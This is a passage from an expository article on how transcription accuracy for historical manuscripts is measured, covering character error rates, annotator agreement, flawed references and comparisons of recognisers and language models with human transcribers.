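A vote removes the extra 7 and the plural "s" and selects "des" over "du". It ties two to two on both the capital B and the choice between "an" and "au". The published answer has "au", but knowledge of the French Revolutionary calendar is more useful here than a vote, and it suggests that "au" may well be wrong. Brumaire was a month in that calendar, and people normally wrote such dates with "an", meaning "year". "7 Brumaire an 9" is 29 October 1800, while "au 9" would mean something like "to the 9th".

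Voting works best when the voters make different mistakes. Here, the recognisers were trained on the volunteers' transcriptions and may make the same mistakes, so two recognisers and a mistaken volunteer could outvote a volunteer who was right.

The consensus text was still useful for training. A recogniser trained on it had a CER of 4.95%, compared with 5.44% for one trained on a randomly chosen version of each line. Training on every human, machine and combined version together lowered the CER further, to 4.34%, so the disagreements did not need to be settled before training.

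### Why agreement is a poor filter

Tarride and colleagues also tried to improve the training data by removing lines on which the versions disagreed. To get each line's agreement score, they measured how far each version was from the consensus and averaged these distances. About four-fifths of the training lines had only one human version, so their scores measured agreement between one volunteer and two machines.

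Removing lines with less than 90% agreement raised the recogniser's CER from 4.95% to 5.53%, and removing those below 99% raised it to 8.51%. The strictest filter left 5,578 of 19,013 lines, so the recogniser had less to learn from. The filter had probably also removed most of the difficult handwriting, because people and machines agree most readily on short, clear lines. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects. The team could have done so by removing the same number of lines at random and comparing the results.

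The same bias affected the test. The team had tested its recognisers only on lines that two volunteers had transcribed identically, so that it could trust the reference. One recogniser got 5.57% of characters wrong on these lines but 8.74% on the lines it had trained on. Recognisers normally do better on lines they have already seen, so the test lines must have been easier. When the team divided the lines at random, the CER on the test lines rose to 10.54%. Some of that increase may come from volunteers' mistakes in the reference, so the recogniser's true error rate is uncertain.

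The team recommends letting volunteers see, correct and vote on each other's work in future campaigns. This might well produce better transcriptions, but agreement between people who have seen each other's answers would no longer measure how differently they read the page.

### Agreement measured with Cohen's kappa

Some studies report Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two people put things in the same category after allowing for agreement by chance:

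κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_o is the share of cases in which the two people agree, and p_e is the share in which they would agree by chance if each assigned categories at random but used each category as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two people judge whether each of 100 characters is clear or damaged, and each calls 80 of them clear. By chance, both would say "clear" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and "damaged" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so the expected chance agreement, p_e, is 0.68. If they agree on 90 characters, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. Kappa is well below the 90% raw agreement because two people who call most characters clear would often agree by chance.

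*DDVR-Net* (Sha, Weng and Zhu, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.91 for the identity of characters in historical Tibetan, Mongolian and Uyghur documents. Its sample of 5,000 pages and roughly 2.2 million characters is far larger than ATHAAR's. Two trained native speakers with experience of historical documents labelled each page independently under a fixed guideline. The researchers calculated kappa before a senior expert settled the disagreements, so the figure reflects the original readings. Kappa was 0.86 for whether each character was clear, partly damaged or severely damaged.

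Readers are much less likely to agree by chance on a character's identity than on its condition, because there are hundreds of characters to choose from. If chance agreement were 5%, a kappa of 0.91 would mean that the readers chose the same character about 91% of the time and differed on roughly 9%. This 9% isn't directly comparable with ATHAAR's 2.6%, because the two figures count different things. Sha and colleagues used only characters they could match between the two versions. If one reader left out a word, its characters might not count at all, whereas CER would count each one as an omission.

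The unit being counted may also differ. Tibetan writing stacks several components into one character, and the real Tibetan pages contain 1,120 different characters. A reader who gets one component wrong gets the whole character wrong, while a CER that counted components separately would record a smaller error.

The pages were also in worse condition than ATHAAR's. More than a fifth of the characters were damaged, some so badly that nobody could reliably identify them from the remaining marks. The readers had to label these too, using context. The kappa of 0.91 therefore includes guesses about damaged characters, and agreement on the clear ones was probably higher.

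### How strictness changes the figure

Luthra, Todorov and colleagues (2022), in *Unsilencing Colonial Archives via Automated Entity Recognition*, measured agreement on a different task, marking every mention of a person, place or organisation in the wills of Dutch East India Company employees. They wanted to index people whom archivists had left out of earlier indexes, including women and enslaved people. The annotators could read historical Dutch and had further training from an archival expert. They worked from text transcribed by Transkribus and could check it against the scans.

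On 307 pages that the team had assigned more than once, kappa was only 0.5 to 0.6 when two marks had to begin and end at exactly the same characters, and 0.7 to 0.8 when the boundaries could differ by up to ten characters. The looser figure is more useful for someone building an index, because the strict count can record a disagreement when both annotators have found the same person. For example, one will mentions "neeff Adam Domingo" ("nephew Adam Domingo"), and the strict count would record a disagreement if one annotator marked the whole phrase and another only the name.

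These figures measure how people mark up a text, not how well they read handwriting. But measurements of transcription depend on similar choices. The same readers could have appeared to disagree more if El Jamiy and colleagues had left special characters in, or less if the Belfort team had ignored capitals.

### Readers with different training

In each of these studies, the readers followed a single project's rules, and ATHAAR's two specialists had also learned them from the same supervisor. Shared rules are sensible when the aim is a consistent dataset, but they can hide differences in how people read. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017) points out that agreed rules for ambiguous cases in recorded conversations can make transcribers agree more without showing that they understood the speech in the same way. The Canterbury Tales Project's rule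 for minims could similarly hide a disagreement.

None of these studies measures how much experts disagree when they trained at different institutions and have never discussed a page. Such experts may disagree much more than ATHAAR's two colleagues did, or less than expected if long experience matters more than a shared guide.

Yang's *Between the Lines* comes somewhat closer by using experts from different fields. A palaeographer, a specialist in the writer Lin Yutang and a digital humanities scholar each transcribed fifty pages of Lin's notebooks, which mix Chinese and English. They received a twelve-page style guide, written instructions for diplomatic transcription and one practice page. Measured against a reference transcription, the Lin specialist's CER was 2.14%, the palaeographer's 3.28% and the digital humanities scholar's 4.11%. The difference between the Lin specialist and the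 palaeographer was not statistically significant.

About a third of the experts' errors fell into a category made up mostly of places where they had standardised Lin's spelling or punctuation. In those places they departed from the instructions but may have read the handwriting correctly.

Yang's scores also don't show how much the experts disagreed with each other. Their transcriptions could differ by anywhere from about 1.1%, if the palaeographer made all of the specialist's mistakes plus others, to about 5.4%, if the two never made a mistake in the same place. Finding the actual figure would require comparing the two transcriptions directly.

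## What an uncertain reference does to an error rate

Yang compared each of the two experts only with a third text, so the difference between the experts is uncertain. The same arithmetic limits what we can learn about a machine's accuracy by comparing its transcription with an imperfect reference.

Suppose for now that each page has one true text, even if nobody has a copy of it. Vidal, Toselli and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Page-Level Assessment of Handwritten Text Recognition*, use the standard name, edit distance, for the number of changes that a CER counts. If 70 changes turn a machine's output into the reference, and another 100 turn the reference into the true text, then 170 changes are certainly enough to turn the output into the true text. Fewer may do. Mathematicians call this the triangle inequality, because the straight line between two corners of a triangle is never longer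 than the detour through the third. With M for the machine's output, R for the reference, T for the true text and d for edit distance, it limits the machine's true errors on both sides:

|d(M, R) − d(R, T)| ≤ d(M, T) ≤ d(M, R) + d(R, T)

In a test of 10,000 characters, a reference with 100 mistakes is 1% wrong, and a machine transcription that differs from it in 70 places has a measured CER of 0.7%. The machine's true error rate is between about 0.3% and 1.7%. At the low end, the machine was right in all 70 places and repeated the reference's other 30 mistakes. At the high end, it repeated all 100 mistakes and added 70 of its own. The percentages are approximate because the correct text, the reference and the machine transcription may differ slightly in length.

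A flawless transcription would have a measured error rate of 1% in this test, which is higher than the machine's. A machine that scores below the reference's own error rate must have repeated some of the reference's mistakes, so such a low score is a warning sign.

Testing more pages doesn't narrow the range if the reference is equally unreliable on all of them. The range matters much less when the machine makes many errors. If the measured error rate is 15% and 1% of the reference is wrong, the true rate is between about 14% and 16%, which is close enough for most purposes.

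Evaluators rarely know how wrong their reference is. El Jamiy and colleagues note that the makers of two large collections of historical print, IMPACT and ENP, specified 99.95% accuracy for the reference transcriptions they commissioned. At that level, a measured error rate of 0.7% would mean a true rate between 0.65% and 0.75%. But 99.95% was only a target, and manuscripts are harder to read than print. ATHAAR's two specialists differed by 2.6%. If there is one true text, the triangle inequality implies that their error rates add up to at least 2.6%, so at least one of them got 1.3% or more of the characters wrong.

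### When a machine repeats the reference's mistakes

Where the true error rate falls within the range depends on how many mistakes the machine and the reference share. Here are two machines tested on the same 10,000 characters against the same reference.

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong characters in the reference | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong characters in the output | 50 | 100 |
| Same mistake in both | 0 | 80 |
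| Differences the program counts | 150 | 40 |
| Measured CER | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| True CER | 0.5% | 1.0% |

If the reference contains 100 mistakes and machine A makes 50 different ones, the scoring program counts all 150 as errors. Machine B makes 100 mistakes, but 80 of them are also in the reference, so the program counts only B's other 20 and the reference's other 20. A's score is therefore almost four times as bad as B's, even though A makes half as many mistakes. If r is the reference's error rate, m the machine's and s the rate of shared mistakes, the measured rate is roughly r + m − 2s.

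Machine B's result could easily arise if someone made the reference by correcting machine B's draft. Suppose the draft has 100 mistakes, and the corrector fixes 20, overlooks 80 and makes 20 new ones. The finished reference then has 100 mistakes, 80 of which are also in the draft, as in the table. Even a more careful corrector's reference would still favour machine B, because any plausible mistake the corrector overlooked would be scored as correct.

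Semnani, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took a risk of this kind in *CHURRO*, which combines 155 collections of historical documents into a dataset of nearly 100,000 pages. They found problems with the transcriptions in sixteen collections, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro suggest corrections, and reviewed its suggestions. They also used a vision-language model to restore spacing, line breaks and accents, and checked samples by hand. Then they tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on the result. On print, it scored 1.4 percentage points below the team's own model, so even a small advantage from having helped correct the transcriptions could affect the gap. The team's model may also have had an advantage, because it was trained on pages prepared in the same way. The published scores don't show which model gained more.

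*Evaluating Cloud and Self-Hosted OCR Systems for Arabic, English, and French Documents* (2026) uses a transcription by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the reference for each of its 315 pages, because most of them had no human transcription. The study sensibly leaves that model out of the ten systems it compares, and it describes the scores as agreement with the model rather than accuracy. However, other models can make the same mistakes as the reference model, and the scores would count those mistakes as agreement.

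A machine can also learn a reference's transcription conventions in training. Sedukhin and Kostin (2026), in *asr_eval*, demonstrate this with speech recognition, which uses the same error measures. They trained versions of OpenAI's Whisper on Russian voice messages and tested them on other messages from the same dataset. Then they transcribed 500 of the test messages again from scratch, listing every acceptable version of each word. One model's WER fell by about 3 percentage points in the first 800 training steps when measured against the original transcriptions, but it didn't improve at all against the new ones. The model had apparently learned the original transcribers' conventions, including which of two spellings they preferred for a common swear word. A handwriting recogniser trained on one editor's transcriptions and tested against others by the same editor could likewise score better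 without reading the manuscripts more accurately.

### When there is no single true text

Assuming one true text no longer helps when experts disagree about a reading. Suppose a page of 10,000 characters has 100 places where 60% of experts read an n and 40% read a u, and everyone agrees about the rest.

The best a machine can do is get the uncontested text right and choose the n every time. If an evaluator then picks one expert at random to write the reference, the machine will differ from it in 40 places on average, so its expected CER is 0.4%. Choosing the u every time would raise this to 0.6%. No improvement in the machine can bring the average below 0.4%, because the remaining "errors" are disagreements among the experts.

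Experts do slightly worse when scored against each other. Two experts picked at random disagree at a 60/40 place with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%, so their expected CER is 0.48%. The machine beats the average expert by always choosing the majority reading, which may be wrong, even if it can't read the marks any better than the experts can.

The error rate in a single test may be far from the average. If each expert judges every place separately, most references will give an error rate fairly close to 0.4%. But experts often learn shared habits from a teacher or a project. If 60% of them always read n in such places and 40% always read u, the machine's error rate will be 0% against an expert from the larger group and 1% against one from the smaller group.

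An effect of 0.4 percentage points would be a small part of a 10% CER but most of a measured CER of 0.5%. Sedukhin and Kostin similarly estimate that 1% to 2% of words in clear speech have more than one acceptable written form. If alternatives missing from the reference account for 1.5 points of a system's 3% WER, half of its errors are spurious.

### Faults in published references

The Bullinger dataset shows how large the effect can be on real manuscripts. It has about 155,000 lines from the letters of Heinrich Bullinger, a sixteenth-century Swiss church reformer. Page-by-page transcriptions already existed, so the dataset's makers used a Transkribus tool to match the text to images of single lines. Where the writer had split a word between two lines, the tool usually put the whole word on one of them and deleted the fragment from the other. A recogniser that read both lines correctly would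 be marked wrong on both. Some transcriptions also spell out words that the writer abbreviated.

In *Impact of Ground Truth Quality on Handwriting Recognition* (2023), Jungo, Vögtlin and colleagues looked for these faults in the test set. They picked out lines that seemed likely to contain a split word, partly by finding where a recogniser's output was longer or shorter than the reference at the start or end of a line. People then checked 1,900 suspect lines against the images and corrected 77% of them. The team scored two recognisers on these lines before and after the corrections, leaving out the few that nobody could settle.

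| Recogniser | CER, whole test set | CER, suspect lines, original reference | CER, suspect lines, corrected reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyLaia | 9.13% | 19.47% | 12.89% |
| TrOCR | 10.74% | 18.56% | 14.54% |

The recognisers' output was the same both times, so about a third of PyLaia's apparent errors on these lines came from the reference. The corrections also reversed the order of the two systems. TrOCR includes a pre-trained language model, and Jungo and colleagues observe that such systems tend to complete a word whenever they can. That may be why TrOCR scored better than PyLaia against the original reference, which contained many wrongly completed words.

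These figures don't apply to the whole dataset, because the team chose lines that looked suspect. On the complete test set, PyLaia was ahead even with the original reference. The result is still a serious warning for anyone comparing recognisers whose error rates differ by a point or two.

A reference can also leave out part of the page. Semnani and colleagues examined 50 examples from their dataset after cleaning it, and in two of them the reference was missing some of the text. One of these references began halfway down the left-hand column. If a reference contains only half of a page's text, a perfect transcription of the whole page has a CER of 100%, because the program counts every character of the other half as an insertion. The sample is small, so the true share of pages with missing text could be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%. If 4% of references were each missing half the text,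 the omissions would add 4 percentage points to a perfect reader's mean CER but leave the median at zero.

### Different scores for the same two texts

Even with a flawless reference, the score depends on the program that calculates it. In *A survey of OCR evaluation tools and metrics*, Neudecker, Baierer and colleagues (2021) ran five evaluation programs on 378 pages from historical books and 465 from historical newspapers. (OCR, or optical character recognition, is the usual name for software that reads print.) Each program compared the same machine output with the same reference, but the character error rates (CERs) varied so much that the team advises against directly comparing CERs from different programs.

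Differences in the order of the text can raise the word error rate (WER). Vidal and colleagues give an example of a two-column page from the papers of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. The machine got every word right but read straight across both columns, and its WER was 70%. A reader could often defend several orders, for instance where a page has notes in the margin, but the reference uses only one. Vidal's team recommends also publishing an error rate that ignores word order. In the Bentham example that rate would be zero, which would show that the whole 70% came from the layout.

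Another cause is the way computers store characters. Unicode, the standard list of characters, can represent "ä" either as one character or as an "a" followed by a separate pair of dots, and the two look identical on screen. If the reference for "Kälte" (cold) uses the single character and the output uses the pair, a simple program counts a substitution and an insertion in a five-letter word, for a CER of 40%. OCR-D, a German project on the recognition of historical print, has evaluators convert both texts to the same form first. But this conversion doesn't cover many medieval signs, because Unicode has no official entry for them and scholars store them in a range reserved for private use. OCR-D warns that evaluators have to write their own rules for these.

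OCR-D also divides by a different number, the sum of errors and correct characters, which keeps its CER from exceeding 100%. When a machine transcribes "paid 1766 to Jno Smith" as "paid 1766 to John Smith", the usual formula gives 3/22, or 13.6%, and OCR-D's gives 3/24, or 12.5%.

Evaluators also clean both texts before comparing them, which can greatly change the result. Arabic scribes sometimes stretched a word by lengthening the line between two letters, and a transcriber can record this with a special character. In one line of the ATHAAR test, a long stretch caused Gemini 3 Flash to produce 4,037 characters where there should have been 11. That line raised its CER on a whole group of manuscripts from 18.9% to 74.3%. El Jamiy's team removed the stretching characters before scoring, which brought the figure back down. The lower figure is a better guide to how well the model reads most lines,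 but it hides a failure that anyone running the model on a whole library would want to know about.

Some cleaning is harder to defend. *Multimodal LLMs for OCR, OCR Post-Correction, and Named Entity Recognition* (2025) criticizes researchers who make their systems look better by counting only unaccented letters and digits, which hides mistakes in punctuation and special characters. It reports both a strict and a lenient score, much as Humphries did for Gemini 3. The lenient score excludes some differences that come from experts' decisions about ambiguous marks, but also some real mistakes.

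Publishing the cleaning rules takes little effort and lets other people repeat the calculation. For a similar reason, Romein and colleagues ask projects to publish their transcription conventions with the reference. Published rules make a score easier to interpret, but they don't correct a wrong date in the reference.

### Adjudication

Adjudication, in which a third person settles the differences between two transcriptions, removes most slips but leaves any mistake that both transcribers made. Suppose each transcriber gets 1% of characters wrong, including 0.2% where both make the same mistake. They will disagree on about 1.6% of characters, and even a perfect adjudicator will leave the shared 0.2% in the reference.

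Adjudication helps less with contested readings. When the senior expert in Sha and colleagues' Tibetan, Mongolian and Uyghur project chose between two readings of a severely damaged character, the dataset gained a definite answer, but the expert was still guessing from context. In the 60/40 example, appointing a senior expert would only replace a randomly chosen expert with a particular one.

Sedukhin and Kostin added a further check to their Russian test set. After one person had transcribed 92 recordings and another had verified the work, the researchers compared the transcriptions with the output of several speech recognisers and rechecked the places where many of the recognisers seemed to be wrong. They found many errors in the transcriptions, including places where the transcriber had written one acceptable version and not thought of another. This check takes little effort, but it finds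 only errors that the recognisers don't share. Nearly every correction will therefore improve the recognisers' scores, while errors that already inflate those scores will remain.

### Accepting several readings

An evaluator can instead give the scoring program more than one right answer. In Sedukhin and Kostin's notation, a reference for the account book could read "paid {1765|1766} to Jno Smith", and either year would count as correct. The notation also has a wildcard, which matches any words, for passages that nobody can make out.

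McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts*, tested the idea on sixteen hours of podcasts. Their employer, the transcription company Rev, supplied two human transcriptions of each episode. One kept every "um" and repeated word, and the other tidied the speech a little. A program combined the two into a single reference that branches wherever they differ, and each machine's score came from the route that gave it the fewest errors.

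OpenAI's system had a WER of 11.21% against the full transcription and 9.62% against the tidied one, but only 5.45% against both together. Cleaning rules that removed filler words and repetitions and standardized numbers and spellings lowered the 11.21% only to 9.23%.

The choice of a single reference could also determine which system had the lower error rate. Rev's own recogniser can produce either style. In its full style, its error rate was 8.03% against the full transcription and 12.33% against the tidied one. In its tidy style, the rates were 12.47% and 7.06% respectively. With both references accepted, the two settings were almost level, at 5.43% and 5.24%.

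Adding a reference, even a bad one, can lower a system's error rate or leave it unchanged but can never raise it, because the program picks the most favourable route through the transcriptions. If one transcriber mistypes a name, the mistake becomes an accepted answer, and McNamara and colleagues admit that their method can hide human errors in this way. It can also accept mixtures that nobody wrote. When the program could switch between transcriptions at every word, it would have accepted "i'm guessing this is i'm imagine you had to guess". The team let it switch only between longer stretches, which prevents most such nonsense.

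Similar mixtures could cause trouble in manuscripts. If two archivists disagree about the year of a letter, and the year appears twice, a machine could write 1765 the first time and 1766 the second and still match the reference, although both archivists would reject the result. Wildcards are riskier still, because a vision-language model is most likely to invent text where a passage is damaged, and a wildcard would let it insert any amount of text there without penalty. Evaluators should accept only readings that a competent person has defended from the image, and use passages that nobody can read to test whether the machine leaves a gap.

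### Scoring contested places separately

McNamara's team also scored each system only on the words that both transcribers had written, which gave OpenAI a WER of 4.43%. For manuscripts, an evaluator could publish one error rate for the text that experts agree on and, for the contested places, report separately how often the machine gave each expert's reading, how often it marked the place as doubtful, and how often it produced something that no expert had suggested. A reading that no expert suggested is much more likely to be a mistake than one that 40% of experts would accept, but an ordinary CER can't distinguish the two.

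Numbers should be scored separately for the same reason. El Jamiy's team transcribed the 2,618 digits in its dataset in a way that lets evaluators score them apart from the running text, where errors in them would hardly affect the CER.

This approach has two weaknesses. The agreed text is easier than the page as a whole, as the Belfort test lines showed, so its error rate will look too good if quoted alone. Two readers will also miss many contested places. Where experts split 60/40 between two readings, two experts chosen at random will agree 52% of the time, and three will all agree 28% of the time, making the place look settled.

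### Weighting readers by their reliability

A project with three or more transcriptions can use the extra ones to correct mistakes, as McNamara's team recommends. A simple vote counts every reader equally. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to give better readers more weight without knowing the right answers in advance. Their example used several anaesthetists' assessments of the same patients.

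Applied to transcription, the method starts with a rough guess at the true text, such as the majority reading in each place. It estimates how often each reader writes one character when the guess has another, then uses those estimates to calculate the probability of each possible reading, giving more weight to readers who appear more accurate. This produces a better guess at the text, and the method repeats the two steps until the results stop changing.

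Suppose one reader gets 95% of difficult digits right, two others get 60% right, and each digit is equally likely to be a 5 or a 6. The first reader sees a 6 and the other two see a 5. The odds for the 6 are (0.95/0.05) × (0.4/0.6)², or about 8.4 to 1, so the method gives the 6 a probability of about 89%, although a majority vote would have chosen the 5.

The calculation assumes that readers make their mistakes independently. If two of them learned a wrong reading from the same teacher, they will keep agreeing, and the program may rate them as reliable and the third reader, who is right, as careless. The calculation also needs more than two readers, since a disagreement between two people doesn't show which of them is better. Finally, it assumes there is a true character to find. It will still produce a probability at a contested place, but a figure of 89% would then reflect the readers'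 records elsewhere more than the marks on the page.

### Keeping every reading

Barbara Plank, a specialist in language technology, argued in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022) that researchers too often treat disagreement between annotators as noise. Some disagreement comes from carelessness, but some reflects real ambiguity or reasonable differences of judgement, and a dataset with a single answer for each item loses that information. She urged researchers to keep and publish each annotator's answers.

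For manuscripts, this would mean publishing each expert's transcription alongside any agreed version. It is probably the most useful of these remedies because it lets later researchers apply the others. They need the individual transcriptions, not just the consensus, to accept several readings, score contested places separately, weight the experts differently or bring in a new adjudicator.

However, the separate versions shouldn't all count as equally good. "Brtabt" for "Bryant" is a typing error, not an alternative reading, and someone has to remove such slips before treating the remaining differences as real disagreements. A handful of readers also gives only a rough idea of how opinion divides. If experts in general split 60/40 between two readings, there is a 35% chance that most of a panel of three will favour the minority reading.

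### The case for one fixed reference

All these methods cost money, and McNamara's team estimates that a second transcription roughly doubles the price of a reference. A project with a fixed budget could instead transcribe twice as many pages once each, which is the better choice for some purposes.

If a reference's mistakes are random, they raise every machine's error rate by about the same amount. Sedukhin and Kostin make this point even though they favour multiple readings. Against a reference that is 1% wrong, two machines with true error rates of 0.5% and 0.8% will score about 1.5% and 1.8%, which are both too high but keep the machines in the right order and the gap between them at 0.3 percentage points.

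A fixed reference also shows what has changed between two tests. *Unadapted Multilingual ASR on a Garrusi Kurdish Evaluation Set* (2026) compares several ways of preparing the output of speech recognisers for a Kurdish dialect. It scores all of them against the same 9,763 words, so any change in the error rate must come from the output. With several accepted references, the number of reference words can also vary. In the podcast test, one system matched a version of the reference with 184,918 words and another matched a version with 182,711, so their error rates had slightly different denominators.

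The argument depends on the reference's mistakes being unrelated to the machines' own. It fails for machine B, the Russian speech models and TrOCR on the Bullinger letters, which all shared, or may have shared, mistakes or habits with the reference. A single reference is therefore good enough for ranking machines that neither helped make it nor trained on similar transcriptions, if the gaps between them are reasonably large. It is a poor basis for claiming that a machine has a true error rate of 0.5%, or that it has overtaken people. A person who trained with the reference's author will also share that author's conventions and perhaps some mistakes, and will score better than an equally good reader from elsewhere.

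## Tests of machines against human transcribers

Machines have made fewer errors than people in several tests on historical documents, but the people were mostly amateurs or students. Experts usually made only the reference transcription, so the tests don't show how many mistakes those experts would make.

### Amateurs and Venetian tax records

*Comparing human and machine performances in transcribing 18th century handwritten Venetian script* (2018), by Ares Oliveira and Kaplan, is the study of amateurs and archivists that Humphries and colleagues found in 2024. Over two years, archivists in Venice had transcribed about 23,000 small images cut from eighteenth-century tax records, mostly showing names of people and places. Ares Oliveira and Kaplan trained a neural network on nine-tenths of the images and kept the rest for testing. They then paid Italian speakers on a crowdsourcing website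 to read the test images.

The study screened these readers with images whose correct transcriptions were known, and left out anyone whose accuracy fell below 60% or who transcribed fewer than 50 images. Measured against the archivists' transcriptions, the remaining readers had an average CER of 13.3%, compared with 8.0% for the network. Only a few readers did as well as the network.

Some of the network's lead probably came from its training on the archivists' conventions. With capitals and punctuation ignored, the gap shrank from 5.2 to 3.3 percentage points, with figures of 10.5% and 7.2%. The network had learned how the archivists treated such details from more than 20,000 examples, but the paid readers had no chance to do the same. Because the researchers divided the images at random, the network had probably also been trained on the handwriting of clerks who appeared in the test images.

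Ares Oliveira and Kaplan conclude that the network was better than the average amateur but not yet as good as the experts. The second conclusion was true by definition, because the archivists' readings counted as correct. To measure expert performance, the researchers would have needed other archivists to read the same images. The network was accurate enough to make more than two million pages searchable, which was its purpose, because a search that allows for misspellings can often find a name with one wrong letter.

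### Student assistants and German patents

The economic historians Niclas Griesshaber and Jochen Streb compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with two student assistants in *Multimodal LLMs for Historical Dataset Construction from Archival Image Scans*. They used German patent registers, which are printed rather than handwritten but still awkward to read. Each page has 20 to 50 short entries in two columns, and the volumes from 1894 onwards are in Gothic type, which the students needed an aid to read. The students copied one randomly chosen page from each of 41 volumes and took about two hours per page.

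Griesshaber and Streb first compared Gemini's output with the students' text. The students had skipped some entries that Gemini included, which the researchers at first suspected the model of inventing. The students had also swapped digits, typing patent number 299178 as 299187. The students then spent about two more hours per page correcting their work, until the researchers knew of no remaining errors. Measured against this corrected version, Gemini had the lower CER on 27 pages, the students' first version did on 13, and the two tied on one.

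The researchers also checked five pieces of information in each entry, using a second, cheaper Gemini model to extract them from the first model's transcription. They allowed small differences in long fields such as titles but required patent numbers to match exactly.

| Field | Gemini, correct | Students, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Patent number | 99.5% | 97.9% |
| Date | 98.9% | 98.5% |
| Place | 91.4% | 90.7% |
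| Patent holder | 92.2% | 94.9% |
| Title | 93.4% | 96.9% |

The students did better than Gemini on patent holders and titles. Griesshaber and Streb attribute this to the long s, which the students were told to type and Gemini kept replacing with a modern s. An economist counting patents would care more about the numbers, where the students made about four times as many errors as Gemini.

The comparison probably favors Gemini. The students' text was an unchecked first draft, and the same students produced the reference once they had twice as much time. The researchers also revised their instructions to Gemini several times to bring its output closer to the corrected text of the same 41 pages, so its accuracy on the other 9,521 pages may well be lower. The evidence, which Griesshaber and Streb call tentative, is still fairly convincing for the choice they faced. They could not have paid students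 to check every page twice, since even a single pass would have cost an estimated €245,000. Gemini processed the whole collection for about €1,200.

### Fifty pages of English handwriting

The historians Mark Humphries and Lianne Leddy have tested successive models on the same fifty handwritten pages since 2024. The pages contain 9,911 words by 33 writers and date from 1761 to 1827. They include letters, memoranda, diary entries and legal documents, mostly about the North American fur trade. The images are as uneven in quality as those a historian normally works with. Thirteen come from black-and-white microfilm, eleven come from a phone or similar device, and some are blurred or dark.

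Humphries and colleagues chose unpublished pages because a model can reproduce a transcription from its training data instead of reading the image. Early in the project, they tried documents from well-known collections at McGill, Harvard and the University of Michigan. Gemini 1.5 Pro stopped on nearly every one, with an error code that Google uses when a model may be repeating its training data. Error rates on such documents were also far lower than on the fifty unpublished pages. A historian who tests a model on a famous letter could therefore greatly underestimate its error rate on unpublished documents.

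Each system transcribed the fifty pages ten times, and the team averaged the results. The table gives the strict scores and the modified ones, which ignore capitals, punctuation and corrected misspellings. For Gemini 3 Pro, Humphries also excluded formatting differences and ambiguous or illegible text, so its modified scores aren't quite comparable with those from 2024.

| System | Year of test | Strict CER | Strict WER | Modified CER | Modified WER |
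|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 11.0% | 23.0% | 9.0% | 14.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 8.5% | 18.8% | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Transkribus (Titan) | 2024 | 8.0% | 19.7% | 6.6% | 13.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 2024 | 7.3% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 8.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 4.28% | 9.03% | 2.53% | 4.38% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 1.67% | 4.42% | 0.69% | 1.33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 2.30% | 5.59% | 0.85% | 1.91% |
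| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2026 | 2.99% | 6.92% | 1.28% | 2.58% |

In 2024 the best vision-language model was only slightly ahead of Transkribus, which had not been trained on the writers' hands. The team got much better results by having Claude correct Transkribus's draft with the image in view, which lowered the modified CER to 1.8% and the modified WER to 3.5%. A year later, Gemini 3 Pro alone did better than this combination. OpenAI's models did not improve in the same way, and the one Humphries tested in November 2025 had a strict CER of 16.81%, worse than GPT-4o's.

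In *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it's a Bitter Lesson*, Humphries counts 500 documents and 100,000 words per test, but these totals include ten repetitions of the same documents, which makes the test look larger than it is. Gemini 3 gave almost the same transcription each time, so the repetitions show that the model is consistent but add hardly any evidence about how it would do with a writer outside the 33 in the sample.

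Humphries also reports which settings worked best, including one that controls how much text a model generates to reason about a problem before it answers. Gemini 3's scores were up to 75% better with this setting at its minimum, perhaps because longer reasoning leads the model to revise a correct first reading. Because the team chose the settings using the same fifty pages it tested on, the error rate on new pages may be a little higher than 1.67%.

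The gains have not been steady. Gemini 3.1 Pro made over a third more character errors than Gemini 3 Pro on the strict count. Humphries ran it with a little more randomness in its choice of words, which could account for some of the difference, but he considers such declines common. Companies adjust their models for other purposes, which can make them worse at reading old handwriting. By then Google had withdrawn the preview version of Gemini 3 Pro that Humphries tested, so users could not go back to it. An archive therefore needs to test each new version on its own pages, even if the previous version did well.

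### Whether Gemini 3 reached expert level

Humphries wrote that Gemini 3 had reached "expert human levels of performance" on English texts. Apart from the reference, he had no human transcriptions of the fifty pages to compare with the model's, so he used published error rates for people copying typewritten text. In a 2022 study, 1,301 university students had CERs of about 12% to 21%. In a study from the 1980s, novice typists averaged 3.2% and experienced ones 0.95%, with a range of 0.4% to 1.9%. One of the best typists on record had a CER of about 0.23%.

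Gemini 3's strict error rate of 1.67% falls between those of the novices and the experienced typists. Its modified rate of 0.69% is better than the experienced typists' average, but this comparison is uneven. Excluding ambiguous capitals is fair, because typists copying clear type never face them. But Humphries also excluded ordinary punctuation errors, and a typist who typed a comma instead of a full stop would normally have been marked wrong.

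Humphries argues that the typists' error rates are the lowest one could expect from people transcribing manuscripts, because handwriting is harder to read than type. This is reasonable for someone who types a page once and moves on, but not for experts who check their work. According to the research Humphries cites, 68% of typists' errors are mechanical, such as hitting a neighbouring key, and proofreading removes many of these. The editors of the Taylor and Fillmore letters go over every manuscript at least four times, so their finished text could easily have fewer errors than a fast typist's copy of a clean typed page, even though the handwriting is harder to read.

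The guarantees of commercial transcription services are no better as a standard. In 2024 Humphries and colleagues took "99% accuracy" to mean one wrong word in a hundred. *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly*, a later post about the same tests, takes it to mean one wrong character in a hundred. Gemini 3 misses the first standard even on the modified count, with a WER of 1.33%, but meets the second, with a CER of 0.69%. The tests also did not measure whether the services meet their guarantees.

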